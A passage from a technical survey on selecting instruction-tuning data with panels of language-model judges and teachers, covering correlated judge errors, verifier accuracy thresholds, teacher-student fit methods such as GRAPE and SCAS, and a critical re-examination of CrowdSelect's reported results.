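The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often a majority is right, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time, with r = 0.5. In one panel, the judges all give the same verdict on half the questions and vote independently on the rest, and the majority is right 80% of the time. In another, all nine judges get the same 7 of every 13 questions right, and on the other 6 each has an independent 35% chance of being right. The majority is then right only 62% of the time, less often than any single judge. Condorcet's first condition fails on the hard questions, where voting reduces the chance of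 being right from 35% to 17%.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. Like averaging repeated scores from one model, it reduces the judges' independent errors but not the errors they share. If all the judges overrate long answers, for example, the average score for those answers will also be too high.

For data selection, this has an awkward consequence. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the pair's real quality q, an error b that all the judges share, and the judge's own error e. If these are independent and normally distributed, and the developer keeps the pairs with the highest average scores, the average quality and the average shared error of the selected pairs are

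$$\bar{q} = \frac{i\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/N}}, \qquad \bar{b} = \frac{i\,\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/N}}$$

where i depends only on the share kept and is about 2.06 for the top 5%. With standard deviations of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 1 for each judge's own error, going from one judge to nine raises the average quality from 1.38 to 1.77. It also raises the average shared error from 0.34 to 0.44. The larger panel picks better pairs, and those pairs reflect the judges' common bias more strongly.

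### How alike are the models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%.

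Random choice is a weak comparison, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would also tend to pick those. But some of the similarities are hard to explain that way. Models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes.

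Stronger models seem to agree more when they are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' HELM regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a 5.5-point rise in agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less, and a shared developer and a shared architecture were each associated with a rise of about 7 points.

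Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is what that probability would be if they had the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of them. If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the rise, because two good models that both answer a mislabelled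 question correctly are counted as making the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). A panel whose mistakes resemble the teacher's will probably let more of the teacher's errors into the training data.

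But most instruction data aren't multiple-choice questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured similarity by comparing embeddings. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

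These figures look less striking beside a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a reference, and these have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling responses alike. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, and most of the many other comparisons were rare.

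Jiang and colleagues also gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. Scores from judge models and reward models followed the human average less closely when people disagreed about a response, or when the responses were about equally good. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence of quality for stories and advice than for questions with a definite answer.

### Measurements of whole panels

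*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine judges from seven model families three tests of whether one sentence follows from or explains another. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, but a simulation with independent judges of the same accuracy predicted about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8% on the main test and beat the panel on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

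Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so part of the judges' shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, a task closer to data selection. On that test, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, though a developer would need labelled examples to identify that member. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the main test raised the correlation to 0.46.

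Later measurements are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check labels for online shopping data, found that 21 combinations of judge and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat every individual judge, so a few effective votes can be enough to help. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models would be worth only 1.2 independent votes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), none of the panels that took the median score of several judges was reliably better than the best single judge.

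Pairwise correlation can also underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that no method of choosing among the models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. But some of these failures may come from how the answers were matched to the key. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that a single model got at least one of 12 attempts right on 98.6% of the full set of 500 problems.

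### Can a better panel solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to choose judges from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

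$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, reading each model's verdict from its internal states. With one method of reading those states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint errors rose slightly. An inaccurate judge from a different family can easily be a worse choice than an accurate one from the same family.

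They also propose a check that needs no labels. A developer gives two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania" and "Dodoma is not the capital of Tanzania". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses cases where both judges are consistently wrong, such as when both reject the first claim and accept the second.

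Weighting helps when some judges are known to be much better than others. For independent judges, the best weight for one with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). If three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 79% of the time. With weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, the best judge always outvotes the other two, so accuracy rises to 90%. But *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that weighted voting can fall short of the best possible rule when judges share causes of error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting by accuracy raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the main test, and Dawid and Skene's method lowered it by 1.3 points. *CARE*, which models the shared causes, reports up to 26.8% less error on 12 benchmarks.

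A different approach is to have the models answer the question themselves and compare their answers. This can work better than voting on a pair, because a keep-or-discard verdict can be wrong in only one way, whereas an open question has many wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, err independently, and choose evenly among m wrong answers when they err. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

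$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2/m}$$

This is 69% when m is 1 and 99.6% when m is 100.

Liu tested the idea by taking 12 answers from one model, Qwen3-235B, and choosing the one that matched the majority of a panel of four models from different companies. On olympiad mathematics, the chosen answer was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the most common of the 12 answers and 62.2% when the model scored its own answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the gain over the most common answer was too small to be reliable.

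All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4.0% of olympiad problems and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. No measure of agreement can detect those errors. The MMLU-Pro figure may be inflated. The panel scored only 45.8% on that test, but Chen measured one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 85.0% on a sample of it, so something in Liu's set-up probably lowered the models' scores.

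Checks such as running code against tests avoid the problem more directly, because the result doesn't depend on what the judges learned in training. The tests can be incomplete, though, and if a model wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

### How good does a verifier have to be?

An imperfect check can still be enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple case in which a generator labels examples as one of two classes, a verifier selects some of them, and a linear classifier trains on the selection. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correctly labelled example, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. With unlimited data, the student learns the ideal rule if p is below

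$$p_{\star} = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite if p is above it. The condition p < p⋆ is the same as pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the selected data.

In the earlier voting example, each judge passes 90% of sound pairs and 30% of faulty ones, which gives a p⋆ of 0.75. Requiring all three judges to approve raises p⋆ to 0.96 if they err independently, but leaves it at 0.75 if they always make the same errors.

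The theorem is too optimistic for instruction data, because correct answers about chemistry don't make up for a wrong one about Tanzania. It probably makes more sense to apply the condition to each topic separately. If every judge wrongly accepts Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, φ is 0 and ψ is 1 for that question, so p⋆ is 0, however reliable the judges are on other questions.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a small model that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the true values 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. Training only on answers that passed an exact check nearly doubled accuracy. A verifier that kept every good answer and about half of the bad ones was roughly enough for the new model to match the original.

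In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote news summaries, and Feng and colleagues selected some of them to train a new copy of the model. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but choosing the summaries to which it gave the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method selected examples that were easy to learn. A stronger model, or one that differs more from the teacher, is therefore not necessarily a better selector. Feng and colleagues' estimates of p⋆, based on human-written summaries, closely tracked the results of training. A developer could similarly estimate φ and ψ for a panel from a small set of checked pairs before starting a training run.

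## Whose answer should the student learn from?

After choosing an instruction, a developer may still have to choose among several models' responses to it. CrowdSelect, for example, trains on one of 19 responses to each instruction. A developer could keep the response with the highest reward score, always use the strongest teacher's response, pick a teacher at random, or keep the response closest to what the student would have written. Recent experiments have given conflicting results about which method works best.

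### The highest reward score

CrowdSelect keeps the response that scores highest. To test this, Li, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the best-scoring response to each selected instruction, on a random one of the 19, or on a random one of the top five. These are the students' MT-Bench scores:

| Instructions chosen by | Random response | Random from top five | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
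| Difficulty | 4.688 | 4.870 | 4.738 |
| Separability | 4.785 | 5.008 | 5.056 |
| Stability | 4.581 | 4.956 | 5.088 |
| All three combined | 4.613 | 5.048 | 5.125 |

The model scored 4.302 before training and 4.406 after training on random data. Choosing instructions carefully helped much more when the responses were good. Training on the highest-stability instructions instead of the lowest-stability ones improved the score by only 0.08 points with random responses, but by 0.41 with the best responses. One likely reason is that larger models do better on high-stability instructions, so a random response often comes from a smaller model that did worse.

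The paper says that the best-response rule outperforms the other two, but for difficulty its own table shows the top-five rule ahead by 0.13 points. That lead could easily be noise, though there are also reasons to expect it. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 19 is on average about 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, and a random pick from the top five is about 1.18 above. If reward scores are quality plus normally distributed error, the response with the highest score always has the highest expected quality. The top-five rule can only do better if extreme scores are less trustworthy than high ones, or if the student benefits from more varied responses. Extreme scores may well be less trustworthy on broken instructions, which the difficulty metric tends to select.

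### The strongest teacher

CrowdSelect took its responses from an earlier study of teachers, *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024). Xu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned five students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the same 100,000 instructions, using one teacher's responses each time. They compared 20 teachers by the students' average win rate on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a similar test that has 805 instructions and corrects for length.

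Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which Xu and colleagues call the "Larger Models' Paradox". Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost all the students, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion was better than the 405-billion version. Size wasn't always a handicap, though, since Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall. Students also did relatively well with teachers from their own family. (This may have a cost, because hidden traits can pass more easily between related models.)

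With a second set of instructions, a 4-billion-parameter student had an average win rate of 16.2% when Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher, 14.9% with Gemma-2-9B and 5.7% with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judge liked them less. If so, a teacher's success on these tests depends partly on writing in a style that judges favour.

The stronger model can also be the worse teacher in reasoning tasks, where longer answers and exact scoring make style less important. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, programming and science, most of them with 31,600 examples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on one programming test and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. But QwQ-32B was the better teacher, raising the student's average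 by 1.9 points when it answered the programming questions and 2.6 when it answered the mathematics ones. QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may have helped here too.

A stronger teacher does sometimes help. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on Mistral's small models, found that the weaker of two teachers gave better results in pretraining, but that the models benefited from a more capable teacher in the later stages of training.

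### Adjusting the reward for compatibility

Xu and colleagues compare a large model's responses to a college textbook, which may be excellent but too hard for a primary school pupil. They measure this mismatch by the student's average loss on the teacher's responses before training, and use it to lower the teacher's reward. For a dataset D of one teacher's responses, the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) is

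$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D, \theta)}$$

where r is the average reward score, L is the average loss under the student θ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Xu and colleagues use β = 3. A teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0 gets 10/4 = 2.5, while one with a reward of 8 and a loss of 0.6 gets 8/2.8 = 2.86, so the second is the better choice despite its lower reward.

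The formula predicted the ranking of teachers well. Its rank correlation with the students' actual results averaged 0.889 over the five students. But the best reward model alone reached 0.871, so compatibility added very little, and for one student it made the prediction slightly worse. The choice of reward model mattered much more, as the other two averaged only 0.80 and 0.57. These results only weakly support the textbook explanation.

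The formula also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which training leaves arbitrary. If both teachers' rewards in the example were 9 points lower, the first would score 1/4 = 0.25 and the second −1/2.8 = −0.36, reversing the choice. With negative rewards, a higher loss would improve a teacher's score.

Xu and colleagues also compared responses from a single teacher. For each instruction, they sampled five responses from Gemma-2-9B and trained students on the one with the highest or lowest reward score. The two students they tested had average win rates of 13.9% and 17.4% with the highest-scoring responses, 13.8% and 16.8% with an ordinary sample, and 12.0% and 15.1% with the lowest-scoring responses. Reward scores were therefore more useful for avoiding bad responses than for finding exceptional ones, at least when all five came from one good teacher.

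### The response that fits the student

GRAPE, the method that Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced, ignores the reward and uses only the fit. From the set R(x) of responses to an instruction x, it keeps the one that the student already finds most probable:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y \in R(x)}{\arg\max}\; p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

Here θ₀ is the student before fine-tuning. The idea is that the student gained broad knowledge in pretraining, and forcing it to copy unfamiliar text risks damaging that knowledge. IFD selects among instructions, whereas GRAPE keeps the instructions fixed and selects among their responses, so GRAPE is not the opposite of selecting for high IFD, though it looks like it.

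Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so ranking by the total favours short responses. A response of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each has a log-probability of −69. One of 300 tokens at 0.7 each has −107, so it ranks lower even though each of its tokens is easier to predict. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this bias.

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to about 80,000 programming, mathematics and logic problems from six models and kept those that passed a check. These are the students' averages over nine scores in programming and mathematics:

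| Student | Original answers | Strongest teacher | Three times as many answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The strongest teacher was Llama-3.1-405B. With the original answers, the Qwen student has the same two scores (14.6 and 10.5) on a test of university-level theorems as the much weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama, which suggests a copying error. Even if those two scores had matched GRAPE's, the Qwen student's average with the original answers would have been only 51.0.

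A second experiment used 350,000 instructions that each had at least two responses, taken from two public training sets. The average score covered general knowledge and open-ended requests as well as mathematics and programming. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 30.8 when trained on the least probable responses, 32.8 on random ones and 35.9 on those GRAPE selected. The order was the same for the other two students, and GRAPE's lead over random choice ranged from 2.5 to 3.8 points across all three.

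A student's own responses are the most familiar to it, but they were not the best ones to learn from. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 after this training, compared with 36.8 after training on the original answers, and the other two students also did worse. They attribute this to a loss of variety. However, Xu and colleagues found that the small Gemma 2 model learned best from Google's own instruction-tuned version of it. Presumably Google's training had added abilities that the base model lacked, so the tuned model's responses were familiar in style but still contained something new for the base model to learn.

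### Too familiar or too strange

A student learns little from a very familiar response. Before a model turns its outputs into probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score. If the student gives the correct token a probability of p, one step of training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore has 90 times the effect of one at 0.99. But a large effect may not be useful, because the surprising tokens in a strong teacher's response may belong to an unfamiliar layout or style. Gudibande and colleagues showed that students can copy a teacher's style without gaining its knowledge.

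In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point between these extremes. They had 11 reasoning models each solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students of 3 to 14 billion parameters on each teacher's solutions. They measured unfamiliarity by surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the students, scored 47.6 on the test when the teacher's solutions had an average surprisal of 0.55, 52.0 when it was 0.65, and 42.7 when it was 1.36.

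To find such responses directly, they compare each token's surprisal with its rank, which is 1 for the token the student considers most likely. The rank-surprisal ratio of a response is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1 has a ratio of 1/0.105 = 9.5. One with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank in the thousands has 100/9.21 = 10.9. But a token with a probability of 0.1 and a rank of 2 has 2/2.30 = 0.87. The ratio therefore favours tokens that the student wouldn't usually write but already considers among the best options.

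Each problem had 33 solutions, three from each teacher. These averages over the five students compare several ways of choosing one:

| Rule | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random solution | 44.0 |
| Lowest average surprisal | 45.1 |
| Highest quality according to a judge | 48.5 |
| All from the strongest teacher | 48.8 |
| All from the best teacher for each student | 50.7 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 51.3 |

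Finding the best teacher for a student required training the student separately on each of the 11 teachers' solutions, whereas the ratio can be computed without any training. Mixing teachers at random did not help by itself. For every student, training on randomly chosen solutions gave a slightly lower score than the average of the 11 single-teacher results.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest surprisal is close to GRAPE's rule, yet it barely beat random choice, perhaps because of the type of text. Long reasoning often repeats itself, which makes many tokens easy to predict whether or not the reasoning is good. The candidates in GRAPE's controlled test were ordinary step-by-step solutions that had all passed a check.

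The ratio may be less reliable than these results suggest. Its rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86 with ranks capped at 100, but only 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. The ratio also did poorly in a later comparison, *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.9 over six tests with the ratio and 60.3 with the paper's own method, SCAS.

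Hu and colleagues first removed a possible explanation for the paradox, which is that strong teachers make different errors. They kept only the mathematics problems that nine teachers had all solved correctly, and found that more accurate teachers still didn't consistently produce better students. SCAS then chooses among correct answers by estimating how much each would change the student's parameters. For a question q and an answer a, the cost is

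$$S(q, a) = (1 - \lambda)\, d_A^2 \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q \,(\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

where d_A and d_Q are the student's average losses on the tokens of the answer and the question, μ_A and μ_Q are averages of its internal states over those tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. SCAS picks at random from the cheapest fifth of the answers and recalculates the costs as the student learns. Always taking the single cheapest answer gave worse results, perhaps because the lowest estimate is often too low. CrowdSelect's top-five rule may have helped for a similar reason.

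For open-ended instructions, SCAS chose among ten responses from one teacher. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 68.6 on IFEval with SCAS and 62.7 with the next best method. SCAS led by less than a point for the two smaller Qwen students, so the evidence for instruction following is weaker than for mathematics.

The paper's perplexity method probably didn't test GRAPE's rule, because it most likely chose the least familiar answers. Its ranking has a correlation of −0.84 with the true size of the parameter changes, while SCAS's ranking has +0.84, although both perplexity and SCAS's cost rise with the loss. The perplexity method left the 7-billion-parameter student with only 20.6% on school mathematics, whereas SCAS raised a student of half a billion parameters to 45.0%. A version of SCAS that used only the loss, which is closer to GRAPE, did worse than full SCAS.

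Papers from this autumn still disagree on whether the teacher should be close to the student or distant from it. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) finds that the best teacher is the one whose early tokens give the untrained student the lowest average loss, so a developer can compare teachers without generating complete solutions. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) instead favours distance. In its method, the student writes the response, and several copies of the student with extra information in their prompts act as teachers. For each token, the method discards the teachers that would push the student in a different direction from the majority, then follows the remaining teacher that differs most from the student. Distance is less risky here because the student writes the text and the majority filter removes some errors, though not those that most of the teachers share.

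### Checking answers, or keeping them all

An answer can fit the student well and still be wrong. If the student gives "Dar es Salaam" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Tanzania and "Dodoma" 0.15, GRAPE will choose the wrong answer whenever the pool contains both in otherwise identical sentences. A reward model that has learned the correct capital would choose "Dodoma". The obvious solution is to remove wrong answers first and then choose by fit, as Zhang and colleagues did in their controlled test and Hu and colleagues did for mathematics.

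Guha and colleagues' results complicate this advice. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics, training on answers verified by a GPT model gave an average score of 40.0 across all the tests, compared with 41.6 for a random half of the answers and 41.9 for all 63,200. The best filters for programming and science answers also did no better than using everything, so they didn't filter answers in the final dataset.

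Wrong answers can still do harm. The verifier made its own mistakes, and filtering probably removed more hard problems than easy ones, though the hard ones may have been the most useful. A long solution with a wrong result can also contain many correct steps, and the student learns from every token. A one-line answer about a capital city has no such steps, so an error there does more harm.

A developer can also use several answers to each question. Guha and colleagues compared one, four and sixteen answers per question while keeping the total number of examples the same, so more answers meant fewer questions. In science, after they removed duplicate questions, the average score was 36.2 with sixteen answers and 35.0 with one. In mathematics, it was 40.1 with sixteen and 41.7 with one. They chose sixteen for the final dataset because it let them build a much larger training set from the same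 questions. Variety among the questions helped less than they had expected. For programming, questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the sixteen best sources.

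## Does selection with several models improve instruction following?

Student models trained on data that several models helped to select usually do better than those trained on random data, but it is much less clear that using several models is the reason. The fullest training experiments are for CrowdSelect, which scores an instruction by how well 19 models answer it, and GRA, in which small models review one another's work. CrowdSelect's gain seems to come mostly from training on the best of the 19 responses and less from its choice of instructions. GRA's panel of reviewers added about one point to an average over ten tests, only one of which measures instruction following.

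### CrowdSelect's results

Li, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four students, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, each on 1,000 pairs for three epochs. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote none of the training responses, judged both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, every student was compared with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which has had no instruction tuning. This opponent is weak, so even random training data gave win rates above 70%, and the scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

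| Student | Test | Before training | Random pairs | CrowdSelect as reported | CrowdSelect with stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | MT-Bench | 4.302 | 4.406 | 5.125 | 4.613 |
| Llama base | Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama instruct | MT-Bench | 6.200 | 6.356 | 7.103 | 7.103 |
| Llama instruct | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen base | MT-Bench | 6.043 | 6.500 | 6.625 | 6.288 |
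| Qwen base | Arena-Hard | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen instruct | MT-Bench | 7.138 | 6.793 | 7.131 | 7.131 |
| Qwen instruct | Arena-Hard | 81.6 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

The last two columns differ because the main results for the base models don't all use the stated weights of 1 for difficulty, 1 for separability and 2 for stability. According to the appendix, the reported MT-Bench scores for both base models come from weights of 1, −1 and 1.5, which favour instructions with low separability. The reported Arena-Hard score for Qwen base comes from the stated weights, so its two reported scores belong to two different trained models. With the stated weights, Qwen base did worse on MT-Bench than with random data. Llama base's MT-Bench lead over random data also falls with these weights, from 0.72 points to 0.21, although its Arena-Hard score is slightly higher.

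The instruction-tuned Qwen model had already been trained well by its developer, and training it on 1,000 random pairs lowered its scores on both tests. Training it on CrowdSelect's pairs left its MT-Bench score unchanged and raised its Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points.

### How large is the gain?

The abstract gives improvements of 4.81% on Arena-Hard and 11.1% on MT-Bench for the instruction-tuned Llama model, relative to the best earlier selection method. The MT-Bench figure compares 7.103 with 6.393, the score for InsTag's tag-based selection. But the appendix includes a stronger baseline, a version of IFD that skips the preliminary training step and scored 6.593. This reduces the gain to 7.7%, or about half a point on a ten-point scale. One of the paper's diagrams gives the 7.7% figure.

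For Qwen base, the best earlier method scored higher than CrowdSelect on MT-Bench. That method, which has DeepSeek rate the pairs and keeps the top 1,000, scored 6.900, while Li, Yang and colleagues report 6.625 for CrowdSelect, their own method.

It is hard to know how much of any difference is noise. Li, Yang and colleagues write that they ran each experiment three times and averaged the results, but most of the MT-Bench scores in their main test of the metrics probably come from one round of judging. An MT-Bench score is the mean of 160 marks, which are normally whole numbers, so a single run gives a multiple of 1/160. The mean of three runs would be such a multiple only about a third of the time, yet 22 of the 24 scores are multiples of 1/160, to the three decimals printed. The other two are what a single run would give with one mark missing.

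The paper also reports different scores for what seems to be the same experiment. After training on 1,000 pairs selected for difficulty, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 6.648 in one table and 6.887 in another. In runs with 250 to 10,000 pairs, its MT-Bench score ranged from 6.57 to 6.96 with no upward trend, and 250 pairs gave a higher score (6.850) than 10,000 (6.750). Differences of less than about 0.3 points are therefore weak evidence. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals, typically of 1 to 2 points either way, but these cover uncertainty from the test, not variation between training runs.

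### Better instructions or better responses?

CrowdSelect selects instructions and takes the best-scoring response to each. According to the appendix, its random baseline takes 1,000 random instructions and pairs each with a random one of that instruction's 19 responses. CrowdSelect's lead over the baseline could therefore come from either the choice of instructions or the choice of responses.

Li, Yang and colleagues also trained students on the instructions that scored lowest on each metric, again with the best responses. If the metrics identify useful instructions, these students should do clearly worse than students trained on the highest-scoring ones. On MT-Bench, they did worse in 10 of the 12 combinations of student and metric. On Arena-Hard, the highest-scoring instructions gave better results in only 6 of the 12. (Another table swaps one pair of scores, which would make it 7.) Three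 of the four students did worse on Arena-Hard when trained on the hardest instructions than when trained on the easiest.

These are the average gains over the random baseline, across the four students and three metrics:

| Training data | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring instructions, best responses | +0.09 | +3.5 |
| Highest-scoring instructions, best responses | +0.39 | +3.7 |

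On Arena-Hard, choosing the instructions that the metrics rank lowest improved results almost as much as choosing those they rank highest, probably because both sets had the best responses and the random baseline didn't. On MT-Bench, the choice of instructions seems to matter more, but the average difference of 0.3 points is about the size of the discrepancies between the paper's tables.

A further experiment supports this explanation, although Li, Yang and colleagues present it as evidence that selection with many models beats selection with one. They replaced the best of the 19 responses with the response from a single strong model, either Llama-3.1-405B or Qwen2.5-72B. The best of 19 won 23 of 24 comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the students averaged 79.0, compared with 75.7 for Llama's responses and 74.8 for Qwen's. This is the most consistent result in the paper. But the experiment changed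 only the source of the training responses. Many models still helped to choose the instructions, because separability and stability require scores from several models. The random baseline averaged 75.3 over the same four students, so when one strong model wrote the responses, the selected instructions were on average no better than random data.

Even this doesn't show that a developer needs several teachers. Choosing the best of 19 responses gave 19 chances of a high reward score, while using the single teacher gave one. A fairer comparison would sample 19 responses from one good teacher and keep the best. The choice of teacher matters too, since Xu and colleagues had found that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model was a worse teacher than the 70-billion-parameter version.

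Some evidence favours the instruction metrics. The March 2025 version of Li, Yang and colleagues' paper includes Arena-Hard scores for students trained on random responses, but the published version omits these scores. The Llama base model scored 80.4 with instructions selected for difficulty, 80.6 for separability and 77.0 for stability, compared with 75.3 for the random baseline. Each metric on its own therefore helped even with random responses. However, combining the three metrics gave a score of 71.9, below the baseline.

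The same table gives reason to doubt the random baseline. Its two scores, 4.406 and 75.3, are listed there as the best-response results of a different method, next to 4.470 and 74.5 for random responses. If that column is mislabelled and holds the random baseline, using the best responses did not improve results for random instructions, and the explanation above is wrong. It would then be odd that the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring instructions both beat random ones so regularly.

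### Simpler methods that come close

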